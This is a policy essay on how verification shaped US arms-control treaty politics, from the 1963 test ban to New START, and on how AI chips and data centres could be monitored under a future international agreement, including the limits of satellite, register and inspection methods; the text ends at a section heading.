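Verification seems to have mattered most for Carter and Obama, who lacked hawkish credentials. Few senators pressed Nixon on it, and Bush could dismiss their questions. This is evidence that senators demand more verification from doves, but it doesn't show that doves gain votes by providing it. The best case for a gain is New START, which had few votes to spare. It is hard to believe that all 13 Republicans who backed it would have done so without any inspections. Still, nobody can know how many votes the inspections gained, because senators never voted on a version without them.

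### Other explanations

Relations with Moscow could explain the same results. They were improving in 1972, collapsed in 1979, were good in 2003 and were uncertain in 2010. This pattern matches the votes at least as well as the presidents' reputations do. The two explanations are hard to separate, since Nixon's own diplomacy had helped improve relations before the Senate voted.

Another problem is that both hawkish presidents were Republicans and both dovish ones were Democrats, so senators may have been reacting to the president's party rather than his views. In 1963, 76 percent of the Republicans who voted supported Kennedy's test ban treaty. Only about a third supported New START in 2010, by which time the parties had moved much further apart.

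In 1996, during Bill Clinton's presidency, the Senate approved START II by 87 votes to 4. The elder George Bush had signed the treaty, and 91 percent of voting Republicans supported it. Three years later, only 7 percent of them supported the test ban that Clinton himself had signed. Clinton, a Democrat, was president for both votes, so the president's party alone cannot explain the difference. Republicans may have trusted a treaty more when one of their own had negotiated it, or they may have thought the test ban was a worse treaty.

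*Brakeman or booster?* uses qualitative comparative analysis to study 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021. The method records whether each condition was present in each case and looks for combinations that go with a particular outcome. The strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate, together with other factors, contributed to the decline of American arms control after the Cold War. This fits the New START vote well, but the 1972 and 1979 agreements came before the end of the Cold War.

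The depth of the cuts matters less than one might expect. New START and the Moscow Treaty made cuts of similar depth but had very different receptions. SALT II was broader than SALT I, though, which may have made it harder to pass.

The measure of hawkishness is also rough. Kreps and colleagues place presidents and senators on a left-right scale based mainly on votes in Congress, many of them on domestic matters. On that scale Nunn, the hawk Carter needed, was slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. His reputation on defence counted for more than his place on the scale, which makes the theory harder to test with numbers. With only four cases and at least as many explanations, the history can show how the bargaining worked but not how much each cause contributed.

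### What voters say

Surveys show that Americans support arms control much more than the Senate's recent record would suggest. In *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) surveyed 1,000 adults in autumn 2023 and found that 86 percent favoured negotiating a replacement for New START with Russia and 88 percent favoured negotiating a treaty with China. Support for the talks with Russia was between 84 and 88 percent among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

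These opinions may not be very firm. Only 15 percent of respondents knew what New START dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. Support and opposition add up to 100 percent, which suggests people could not answer "don't know".

The most popular argument against talks was that the other side would cheat. Smetana and colleagues found that 39 percent of Americans surveyed chose this as the most compelling objection to a deal with China, and 29 percent to one with Russia. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024) found that more than a third of respondents in each of five NATO countries gave the same answer about China. Another objection, closer to the credibility gap, was that the current administration would not get good terms. Nineteen percent of the Americans, surveyed while Joe Biden was president, called this the best argument against talks with Russia.

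Kull, Gallagher and colleagues (2019), in *Americans on Nuclear Weapons*, sought more considered answers by giving 2,264 registered voters a briefing and the best arguments on each side. Experts with different views had checked the material. Afterward, 82 percent of the voters wanted to extend New START, including 77 percent of Republicans. The voters also read that Washington accused Russia of cheating on the INF Treaty, and that Russia denied it and accused the United States in turn. Two thirds still preferred to stay in the treaty and work on the problem, including 55 percent of Republicans.

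The Maryland survey cannot show whether inspections increased support for New START. Everyone who answered the question about the treaty had read about the 18 annual visits, so there was no comparison group that hadn't. The researchers also left out the names of politicians who supported or opposed the treaty, and including them might have changed the answers a great deal.

Voice of the People's *Nuclear Weapons* describes a 2019 event at which Americans read about the Iran nuclear deal before discussing it. They read that international inspectors had certified Iran's compliance with the nuclear terms, yet 83 percent of Democrats and only 45 percent of Republicans favoured rejoining. In a separate survey, the gap between the parties over extending New START was just 12 points. The two surveys used different methods, but both agreements had serious inspections, and by 2019 the Iran deal was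 much more closely tied to party politics.

Public support for a deal may also do little to help a president who wants one or hurt a president who doesn't. In January 2026, 85 percent of Trump voters thought Trump should accept Russia's offer to keep New START's limits for another year, according to NTI's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* (2026). He let the treaty expire without doing so. NTI campaigns for such limits, but it admits in *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* that few people were aware of the expiry, so voters are unlikely to punish a president for it.

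### Can politicians change these opinions?

Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf think politicians and experts can shift public opinion on arms control. Their paper, *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025), combines the five-country survey with an experiment in the United States and Britain on "elite cues", signals from politicians and experts about what to think. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *New article on public support for arms control*, the subject is so technical that most people judge a treaty through a few simple ideas, which makes their opinions easy to change. A politician who talks about cheating can therefore hope to weaken support that looked overwhelming in a poll.

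Experiments on related subjects had similar results. Herzog and Baron, working with Rebecca Davis Gibbons, tested how 1,219 Americans responded to criticisms of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Official arguments about security and the treaty's institutional flaws increased opposition the most.

*Messaging and the Bomb* (Kwong 2024) comes closest to testing whether verification works as an argument. In January 2022, 1,000 Americans gave their opinion of the Iran deal, read one argument for it and one against, and then gave their opinion again. Kwong divided them into four groups, and each group read arguments on a different theme. One group read about trust, including whether Iran was trustworthy and what international inspectors could do to enforce the deal.

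Reading both sides lowered support for the deal by an average of 7 percentage points across the four groups, and by the same amount in the trust group. About 10 percent of the trust group's opponents now supported the deal, compared with 4 to 6 percent of opponents in the other groups. But each group had only about 250 people, most of whom had not opposed the deal, so the difference may reflect only a handful of people. Overall, Kwong found no statistically significant difference between the four kinds of message. The trust group also read the arguments for and against the deal together, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the inspections.

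Nobody seems to have published an experiment on nuclear arms control that changes only the inspection terms, so there is no effect size to report. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could describe an otherwise identical treaty to everyone, vary whether a hawk or a dove had signed it and whether it allowed inspections, and see whether inspections narrowed the dove's disadvantage. But the sample would have to be large. With 1,200 people, about as many as Mattes and Weeks used, split equally into four groups, the margin of error on the change in the dove's disadvantage would be around 11 points, so the experiment could miss an effect large enough to decide a close election.

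## How demands for better verification can block an agreement

A president who promises good inspections can expect critics to call them inadequate. Some critics want a safer agreement. Others oppose any agreement, and find it easier to attack the inspections than to argue against limits that most voters support. Both groups ask for more verification, so it can be hard to tell them apart.

### Why no instrument can settle the argument

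Scientists can calculate how likely a network of seismometers, which record ground movements, is to detect an explosion of a given size, but officials have to judge whether that is likely enough. According to Krass in SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, an official who wants to be sure that the rival is complying might insist on a 90 percent chance of detecting a secret nuclear test, while one who only wants to deter the rival might settle for 30 percent, on the view that few governments would run even that risk of exposure.

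The official standards leave the same room for disagreement. Ford (2011), a former senior official in the State Department's verification bureau, writes in *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* that American verification officials have traditionally used the Baker-Nitze test. Verification passes this test if the United States could detect violations that matter militarily, alone or together, in time to respond. This is very close to the "adequate" verification of the 1970s, which Reagan's officials replaced with "effective" verification because they wanted to catch small breaches too.

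Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a network has a 30 percent chance of detecting any one small secret test. It would fail a standard that requires catching every breach. But if the rival needs six tests to develop a useful new warhead, and the chances of detection are independent, the network has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.7^6) of detecting at least one of them. That might satisfy someone who cares only about militarily significant cheating, but not someone who needs the warning by the third test, when the chance is only 66 percent. If a rival who had hidden one test could hide the next five in the same way, the chance of detecting any of the six would stay close to 30 percent.

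Krass describes three schools of American opinion. The "substantive" school worries only about violations that could change the military balance. The "legalistic" school thinks every breach matters, because a rival may use small ones to test whether anyone will object. The "metaphysical" school assumes that the rival is cheating and wants proof that it is not. Amrom Katz, a reconnaissance specialist, expressed this view as a theorem: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The statement is true of any rival and any monitoring system, so no inspection could disprove it.

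Even a sensible military standard can be hard to defend in public. Krass cites a proposal to stop making material for nuclear weapons, under which verification was adequate if it could detect secret production equal to 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. A rival could hide about 1 percent a year, which would hardly affect the military balance. But Krass calculates that 1 percent was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said a president who called this adequate would probably make the front page of the New York Times.

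During the SALT II hearings, a senator asked Brown how his wife would feel if he told her he had been "adequately faithful". Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. A treaty with imperfect monitoring has to be compared with no treaty, under which the rival may build the same weapons openly.

The standard of verification that countries demand also seems to depend more on distrust than on the number of weapons. In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, argued that countries with large arsenals need little inspection, because a few hidden weapons would make no difference, and that they need more as their arsenals shrink. Ford made a similar point fifty years later. But Krass observed that American demands for verification became stricter after 1961, even though the American and Soviet arsenals both grew.

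### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the main problem, because seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor and look for evidence, but Moscow suspected they would be spies.

The Americans at first wanted the right to inspect any tremor they could not identify. They then asked for a fixed quota of 20 inspections a year, which they kept reducing. In a letter to Khrushchev published by The American Presidency Project, Kennedy said he had come down from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten. By early 1963 he was asking for seven and, according to Krass, was privately willing to accept six. The Soviet Union had moved from none to three.

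A misunderstanding made it harder to agree on the number of inspections. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that the number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev later complained that he had talked his colleagues into accepting three, only to find that the Americans wanted more.

Washington treated the number as a technical question. But the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about it, and Krass reports that more and more American experts thought three would be enough to deter cheating. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a government's judgment of how much doubt it could accept.

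Suppose ten suspicious tremors remain unexplained each year, and one of them is a secret nuclear test. Three inspections give a 30 percent chance of visiting the right place, and seven give 70 percent. Someone who only wanted to deter cheating could accept three, but someone who wanted 90 percent assurance would have to reject even seven. With 100 suspicious tremors, the chances drop to 3 and 7 percent, and neither quota is much use unless other intelligence can shorten the list.

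The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. On April 1, 1963, the United States and Britain proposed seven inspections a year, seven automatic seismic stations, and detailed procedures, according to the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). The Soviet Union preferred to agree on the principle before the details. Its negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin had compared the talks to an argument about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Krass imagines an American replying that hunters should first find out whether they can preserve the skin. Both positions were reasonable, but each looked like stalling to the other side.

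Compromising on five would probably not have produced a treaty. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, writes that Kennedy could not persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff to support a complete ban, and did not think the Senate would approve one without their support.

The three governments left underground tests out of the treaty they signed that August. Moscow then withdrew its offer of inspections and said none were needed. The National Security Archive notes that the treaty made underground testing routine, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to carry out well over 1,000 more underground tests. Washington had worried about missing a few small secret tests, but the treaty allowed any number of tests underground. That was less of a loss for officials who wanted to keep testing. The United States also lost a chance to make nuclear weapons harder for other countries to develop,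 a benefit American officials had discussed since the 1950s, according to documents published by the Archive.

### The dispute over muffled explosions

During the talks, American scientists realised that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity. This weakens the signal that reaches distant seismometers. A small American experiment later confirmed the effect.

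Daley uses the dispute to show how people can argue selectively from real uncertainty. The danger depended on things nobody knew well, such as whether a cheater could find suitable ground, dig in secret and avoid leaving other traces. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheater and said any remaining possibility of cheating made the treaty unacceptable. Supporters emphasised how hard the deception would be and what would happen to a government that was caught.

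Opponents and supporters of an agreement could both mislead people with accurate statements. Suppose a cheater has to succeed at four separate steps and has a 70 percent chance at each. An opponent can truthfully say that each step would probably work, while a supporter can truthfully say that the whole plan would probably fail, because the chance of succeeding at all four is only 24 percent (0.7^4). The supporter's figure could be too low, since a government good at hiding one kind of evidence may be good at hiding the rest.

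### The test ban treaty that the Senate rejected

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion. Its designers planned a worldwide network of 337 facilities. Some detect vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the atmosphere, and others check the air for radioactive particles and gases. Once the treaty is in force, a member can also request an on-site inspection, which 30 of the 51 countries on the treaty's executive council must approve.

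A total ban made Reagan's missile treaty easier to verify, but it helps less with nuclear explosions, because a country can set off one too small for any distant instrument to detect.

Opponents in the Senate used this argument in 1999. They also said that the United States might need to test its ageing warheads to check that they were safe and would still work. Shortly before the vote, the Washington Post reported that the CIA could not monitor very small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. Supporters answered that tests that small would be of little use in developing advanced new weapons, and that the treaty would give the United States more information about foreign tests.

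The debate was too short to settle these questions. Senator Jon Kyl, who later bargained with Obama over New START, had been quietly gathering votes against the treaty since the spring, according to *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower 2008). Democrats who did not know this demanded a vote. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered them one with only ten hours of debate, and they accepted. Sixty-two senators then signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but it went ahead on October 13. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority and got 48 votes, with 51 against.

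Bower accepts that many opponents had genuine concerns, but thinks negotiation could probably have resolved the technical ones. He mainly blames a feeble White House campaign and the bitterness left by Clinton's Senate impeachment trial earlier that year. He also notes that American negotiators had given up provisions that might have appealed to moderate Republicans, including an option to leave after ten years and permission for very small tests.

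Jesse Helms and the Center for Security Policy, a conservative think tank, had also attacked the Chemical Weapons Convention as unverifiable, but a Republican Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in 1997. Clinton campaigned hard for it on his second attempt, with help from the chemical industry, retired military commanders and Richard Lugar, the Republican senator who would later support New START. The objection about verification was much the same in both cases, but the chemical treaty had a stronger coalition behind it. It also required less of the United States, which had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons and had no plan to give up its nuclear ones.

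When the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, most of the treaty's monitoring network did not exist. About nine tenths of the network now operates, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first was smaller than one kiloton, less than a tenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2012 that monitoring had improved greatly since the Senate's vote. Barack Obama had promised to pursue ratification, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

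If poor detection had been the main objection, this progress should have won over some opponents. It could not answer every objection, because the network still cannot detect the smallest tests, which Washington has accused Russia of conducting, and it has no bearing on whether American warheads still work.

### Verification as coalition politics

In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, a study of the test-ban talks, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) argues that governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want limits and think they can check them without too great a burden. Governments can fail to agree because rivals design verification as a contest, which gives each of them more reason to cheat or spy, or because people who do not want limits deliberately make the verification problem harder to solve.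 In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher (2003) expects "verification compromises and coalitions" to keep shaping major agreements.

A compromise on inspections has to satisfy undecided senators, who want more access to the rival's sites, and the rival, which wants to give less. It must also satisfy military and intelligence officials at home, who worry about what foreign inspectors will see. Opponents can prevent the compromise by persuading the undecided senators to ask for a little more access. If those senators insist on seven inspections and the rival will accept only three, the deal fails without the opponents having to say that they wanted to go on testing.

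Miller describes a similar struggle within the government before there is a treaty. The State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies must agree on what to propose, and an agency that loses can later take its case to Congress or the public. Military opposition helped rule out a ban on multiple warheads in SALT I, for example. Krass cites the memoirs of Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, who wrote that Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed such a ban. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow was very unlikely to agree.

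Gallagher has been an advocate as well as a scholar. She was executive director of the Clinton administration's task force on the test ban treaty, according to the Global Security Institute's *Nancy Gallagher*. Her argument is also hard to test, because people who use verification as an excuse rarely admit it, but sometimes the evidence is fairly direct. Her 1990 study ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban was not an American priority even if the United States could verify it.

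### When the critics are right

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspections. Members promise only to consult each other if problems arise. In a 1976 explanation that Krass quotes, the American government admitted that violations would be hard to detect in a closed society. It considered the treaty worth having anyway because biological weapons were of doubtful use and would not affect the nuclear balance.

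The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

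The sceptics had been right about Soviet cheating, and the American officials had been wrong to assume that Moscow also saw little use for the weapons. But inspections might not have exposed the programme. Daley notes that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Rejecting the treaty would not have stopped the Soviet work, and the United States gave up little by joining because Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969.

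Suspicion was less reliable in another case. In 1981 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin called "yellow rain" for use in South-East Asia. Many scientists later concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings.

Governments that want a deal can use uncertainty selectively too. Ford describes how American diplomats negotiating with North Korea in 2007 began to express new doubts about whether it had a large secret uranium programme. Ford has a stake in this story, since his bureau had lost an argument over who would write the American verification plan, but the programme was real, and North Korea showed visiting Americans a uranium enrichment plant in 2010. Ford also recalls Bill Clinton's admission in 1998 that automatic sanctions laws put "enormous pressure" on officials to "fudge" the facts about other countries' violations.

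### Signs of a demand meant to be refused

People who sincerely want better verification can usually say what would satisfy them. They can name a violation, explain what harm it would do and describe the monitoring that would catch it. Senator John Glenn's worry about the loss of U.S. listening posts in Iran was specific in this way. By contrast, nobody can satisfy a demand for proof that the rival is hiding nothing.

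People who demand stricter inspections may not be willing to accept the same inspections at home. When a senator suggested that Americans might not want communists in their defence plants, the former CIA director William Colby agreed that Lockheed would not like Soviet colonels walking through its secret works. The United States had the same problem in 1987, when Moscow accepted its proposal for inspections at any time and place.

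A state's response to a concession can also suggest whether it wanted the verification it demanded. In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of what the West had asked for, including foreign control posts at its ports, railway junctions and airfields. The American delegate welcomed this, but within about a week the United States had decided to break off the talks, and it later withdrew its earlier proposals. In July Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", which would have let each country fly reconnaissance aircraft over the other. Krass reports that many people believed Eisenhower expected Moscow to refuse. But Eisenhower also feared a surprise attack, so the offer could have been sincere even if he expected a refusal.

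Another warning sign is a verification standard that changes with the president, as it did for the 15 senators who accepted the Moscow Treaty, which had no inspections, and then voted against New START.

None of these signs is conclusive. The discovery that a country could muffle an explosion was a good reason to ask for more monitoring, even though it changed what monitoring had to achieve in the middle of the talks. Motives can be unclear even to colleagues. During the talks with North Korea in 2003 and 2004, some State Department officials suspected Ford's bureau of trying to wreck the negotiations, while the bureau suspected them of not caring whether North Korea cheated. Ford hopes both suspicions were wrong.

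Daley expects the same contest over AI limits and suggests that experts from both sides test monitoring methods, and possible ways to evade them, before governments settle their positions. Any new demands would then need evidence from testing. An international group of scientists did similar work on monitoring nuclear tests for two decades. Their work helped shape the monitoring system of the 1996 test ban treaty, but the US Senate rejected the treaty.

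## What monitoring of AI chips and data centres can show

If a president negotiated an AI agreement with China, senators would want to know what Chinese violations the United States could detect, and Chinese officials would want to know the same about American violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides monitoring into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and verifying that known chips are not doing forbidden work.

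Methods for monitoring AI chips and data centres range from satellite photographs, which need nobody's permission, to devices attached to the chips. Analysts already use the least intrusive methods, which show where chips are and how many there might be, but not what the chips are computing.

### The size of a forbidden training run

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of that speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip then performs

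10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 32,000 chips. With a tenth as many, the run would take about two and a half years.

Koopmanschap and Barten found proposals for bans at anything from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The choice makes an enormous difference to what monitors have to look for. The power figures below use their estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts:

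| Limit on a training run (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 megawatts |

### Watching sites from outside

Analysts can study a data centre using commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the research group's guide to measuring data centres, lists three features that distinguish a modern AI site from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The number and size of the cooling fans show roughly how much heat the units can remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside can use. Epoch AI then works out which chips the owner was probably buying at the time and how many of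 them that power could run.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied this method to a campus that Huawei is building in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images show three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably holds no powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they found four apparently complete buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers. They judged that three of the four were running, partly because moving fans had left coloured traces in the images.

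Nobody could see the chips themselves, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the models it was selling about four months earlier. This gave an estimate of about 113,000 chips, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s (90 percent range 36,000 to 141,000). The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

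An estimate like this lets a leader say what a site could do. On the assumptions above, Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 36 days, and Colossus 2 could do it in less than three. But the leader still could not say whether a site was training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, because the same chips can do both. Epoch AI often cannot even tell which company is using a data centre.

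Repeated images also give early warning of new data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the campus from the first land clearing in October 2023, and reports that its earlier buildings took about two years to go from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation. Because anyone can buy the images and check the reasoning, a dove could show them to people who would not accept the president's word about secret intelligence.

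Satellite images are much less useful for finding small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program, written by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that looks for data centres in these images. It recognised every site in its test above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100 chips can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Small sites are also hard to identify from records of electricity use, because many ordinary businesses use as much power as a small cluster, and monitors would need the local utility's help to see these records.

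Large sites can also be hard to assess. Epoch AI at first estimated the capacity of a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

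On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more, but they would be looking for sites that a government wanted to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but they do not rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000, a range that includes the 32,000 chips in the example.

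### Counting chips as companies make and sell them

Production and sales records can show how many chips exist, including those in buildings that nobody has found. Very few companies make the essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors at these companies could track each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

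For now, researchers rely on public information. Epoch AI built its database of chip sales from financial reports and analysts' estimates because companies often don't disclose exact numbers, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect much of the remainder to be traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then have roughly a million chips at most, about 30 times what the forbidden run needs.

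Estimates for a single country have the same problem. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Adding up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western cloud services gave about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Working back from what Chinese AI companies seem to need gave about 2.8 million, though the author of that estimate admits to much guesswork. The two figures are remarkably close for estimates of this kind, but the gap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would still be enough for three forbidden runs at once.

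A leader could therefore cite sales records for a rough estimate of a rival's total computing power, but not as proof that the rival has no secret cluster. Monitoring at the factory would be far more precise for new chips, but it would not cover the millions that companies have already sold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey dated November 2024, reports no known central system that had tracked those chips.

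Tracking also becomes harder for outsiders as China makes more of its own parts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. American officials can ask for records from TSMC or ASML, but they would need access to Chinese factories to follow a chip made entirely in China.

### Registers of who owns which chips

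A government can agree to declare its chips, as the United States and the Soviet Union declared their missiles in 1987. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until they can do so safely. Within 120 days, each country would have to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, including its location, the type and number of chips, any serial numbers, and how the chips are connected. Countries would have to update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the list until monitors had certified its destruction.

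The registration threshold of 16 H100s follows from the treaty's limits on training. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. If 16 H100s use a faster, less precise number format and run at half their top speed, they reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to register.

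Inspectors can test a chip register by checking a random sample of its entries. Suppose an owner declares 10,000 chips at a site and 100 are missing. Inspectors who look for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers have about a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If they find all 300, a leader could say with some confidence that the declared chips are where the rival said they were.

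The survey estimated that governments with enough political will could set up a register in less than a year. The register would have the same main limit as the Soviet list of SS-20s, because inspectors can't learn about undeclared chips by checking declared ones, however many they check.

### Asking a chip where it is

Location checks estimate a chip's distance from the time it takes to reply to a message. A server at a known place sends the message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key stored on the chip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow the area further. This can suggest which country or region a chip is in, but usually not which building.

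*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive. It also describes two more intrusive checks. In one, an auditor on a video call directs someone with a camera through the data centre. In the other, the auditor names a chip at short notice and the owner has to send it back. The paper proposes these methods for enforcing American export controls, and suggests that governments could use that experience to test them for later AI agreements.

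The 2024 survey estimated that location checks able to withstand a hostile state would take two to four years to develop. The difficult part is protecting the chip's secret key, because anyone who extracted it could make another device respond in the chip's place. A chip that is disconnected from the network cannot respond, so a missing response does not prove that its owner has broken the rules.

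### Sending inspectors into data centres

Inspectors on site can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register, install cameras and watch the doors, much as American inspectors watched the gates of the missile factory at Votkinsk. They can also compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should need. These checks let a leader say that the chips on the register are in the building and that none has left since the last count.

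*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues, who do not consider the highest level feasible yet. That level combines short-notice inspections with continuous monitoring designed to expose deliberate deception.

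Inspectors can check how chips are connected, even though they cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. Chips running a finished model exchange far less data than chips training one together, because they mostly take in questions and send out text. The survey suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to everything outside it. The groups could still serve users but would be too poorly connected to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could confirm this layout from the network equipment and cameras, without reading the owner's code.

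According to the survey, this is possible within a year using existing technology, which makes it one of the more promising ideas. But the limits could block legitimate uses that move a lot of data, such as generating video. Developers are also learning to train models over slower connections, so a limit that works now may not work for long.

Inspectors could read the code. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and give written approval for any training run above 10^22 operations. Such inspections would need little new technology, but the code and the finished model may be among a country's most closely guarded secrets.

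The easiest claim to verify is that a data centre is switched off, since its power use would show this. That would be useful in an emergency, but proving compliance this way means losing the use of the data centre.

### Evidence of what the chips did

Several methods are meant to show what work a chip has done without giving inspectors free access to the code. One is to measure the chip's electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors get temporary access to the code while they watch a data centre run approved programs, and record the pattern of power and network use. After that, they would need to look at the code again only if the pattern changed.

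Researchers are still gathering the basic measurements that monitoring would need. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 while it trained models, ran finished ones and did other work. Some recordings contain training hidden inside work declared as serving users, which is the case an inspector would worry about most. Much more work is needed to get from laboratory measurements on one type of chip to a system that could monitor a data centre whose owner was trying to mislead it.

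Inspectors could also repeat part of the work. The owner would keep a record of the training data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors would choose some short segments, run them again and check whether they got the same results. This could confirm a great deal about a declared run with a small fraction of the computing it used. But the segments have to be rerun in a data centre that both governments trust to keep the model secret, and none exists. The survey estimated that the method would take one to five years to develop.

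Other proposals record the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores how to take a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, which inspectors could later compare with the owner's records. This is politically attractive because neither government has to trust a processor that the other may have tampered with.

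The most ambitious idea is to seal each AI chip in a box with a second, secure processor that can monitor or restrict the chip's work. Opening the box would destroy the chip. These boxes could eventually replace many inspectors, but the survey estimated that they would take two to five years to develop, and both governments would have to be satisfied that nobody had hidden a weakness in the processor or the box.

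Inspectors can rule out a forbidden run without identifying every piece of work, by showing that too little computing time is left unexplained to complete one. The survey calls this "compute accounting". A run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million hours on one H100. A site with 100,000 of them has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days, so its owner would have to account for about 68 percent of that time. Over a full year the site has 876 million chip-hours, and the owner would have to account for 92 percent, because a forbidden run spread over a longer period takes up a smaller share of the time.

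All these methods apply only to chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that their effectiveness depends on what share of all chips is monitored. Inspectors could account for every chip in one data centre and still miss a forbidden run in another.

### A claim a leader could make in public

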